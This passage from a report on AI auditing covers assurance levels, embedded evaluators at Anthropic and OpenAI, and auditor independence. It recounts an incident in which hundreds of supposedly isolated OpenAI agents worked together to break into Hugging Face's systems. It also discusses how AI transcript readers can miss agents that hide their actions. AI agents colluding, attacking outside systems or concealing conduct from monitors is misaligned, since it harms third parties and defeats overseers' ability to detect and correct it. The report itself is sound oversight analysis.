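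The paper appeared in January 2026, before the new laws and most of the new arrangements, so placing them on its scale takes some judgment. The scale doesn't cover a state center's tests of a public product, since the paper defines auditing as work based on deep access to non-public information. But such a center doesn't have to trust the developer about anything it measures itself. A CAISI test before release, with the safeguards off, is roughly AAL-1. An Illinois audit could approach AAL-2 because it covers internal controls and unredacted documents, but it would fall well short if the auditor only read policies and accepted the staff's explanations.

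METR's work inside Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. The assessments at OpenAI have narrower remits and are closer to AAL-1. No existing arrangement would reliably detect a company that was deliberately deceiving its auditors.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true, with new reviews after major releases or incidents. Annual audits are poorly suited to this, because if a developer releases a new model every two months, the Illinois report could be six models out of date before the next one arrives. The paper also proposes a body to oversee auditors, like the one that inspects American accounting firms, with the power to revoke accreditation. California's registry can remove an auditor after a complaint, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspections. Several contributors to the paper work for groups that do such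 assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in a larger market for them, although they are also asking for stricter oversight of their own work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for an extended period, with some of the access its staff have. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies admit them, and OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

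By mid-October, Anthropic had carried out much of its pledge, but for only one evaluator. Anthropic has three tiers of access, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact some details. Those in the top tier can publish on similar terms and have access close to an employee's. METR's six staff members are the only ones in the top tier. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, were still working out an arrangement.

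Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. It may publicly warn readers that it disputes a redaction, but it may not reveal what the company removed.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison is too generous, because Anthropic can choose and dismiss its inspectors and a bank can't.

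OpenAI started later, in November, and has given its four outside groups narrower assignments. According to Reuters, both companies had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Both programs could reasonably be judged against those requests in a year.

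### What the Hugging Face records showed

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn from a company's transcripts. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its systems, but only OpenAI's internal records showed that about 700 of 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had worked together on the break-in.

Hundreds of agents acted together, which suggests that the runs were not kept apart. That problem needs a different fix from a fault in one run's instructions, which OpenAI might have looked for if only one agent had misbehaved. Tests of the public product would not have revealed this problem.

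The investigation also shows how far transcripts fall short of full access. METR and Redwood Research relied on error-prone AI agents for much of the reading. These errors may not matter much for common behavior. If the AI readers missed 10% of the agents that took part, wrongly flagged 10% of those that did not, and flagged 700 of 1,200 in total, the corrected figure would be about 725. The same error rates would be a much bigger problem for rare behavior. If only 12 of the 1,200 agents had tried to hide what they were doing, the readers would flag about 11 of them along with about 119 others, and people would have to read all 130 transcripts to tell them apart.

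The investigators also couldn't query the model, so they couldn't rerun the task with clearer instructions to see whether the attack would still happen. They depended on OpenAI for the records. The victim's server logs offer a partial check in such cases. If Hugging Face's logs showed connections that matched no transcript, some transcripts would be missing.

### Paid auditors or a public center

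Critics of hired auditors expect them to be lenient, because an auditor that delivers bad news may not get next year's contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence for this from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had someone recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report illegal emissions as legal, and the factories cut their pollution.

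The Illinois law forbids pay that depends on the result, but it lets developers choose their auditors. The Gujarat factories had the same choice, and they did not need to offer a bonus for a clean report because they could hire a different auditor next time.

A reviewer chosen by the developer can still criticize it. Anthropic chose METR, which reported that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration of its research. But METR takes no payment for its assessments and depends on its reputation for independence. A consultancy that audits five AI companies for a living, and hopes to sell them other services, would have a financial reason to avoid criticizing them.

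The objection to a public center is that it sees too little, and New York is weak on this point. NYCAIRR could not have discovered the messages between OpenAI's agents or the difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports, however independent its staff were. On present evidence, lack of access is a more serious problem than lenient auditing, because better rules can reduce an auditor's leniency but can't help a center check material it never sees.

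The two kinds of checker could also correct each other's weaknesses, much as the rechecks did in Gujarat. From 2027, Illinois and New York will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. If Illinois amended its law, it could use this fee to pay auditors that the state assigns. NYCAIRR could then retest a few claims from each published audit report, choosing ones it can test with a public account and not telling the auditor in advance which ones.
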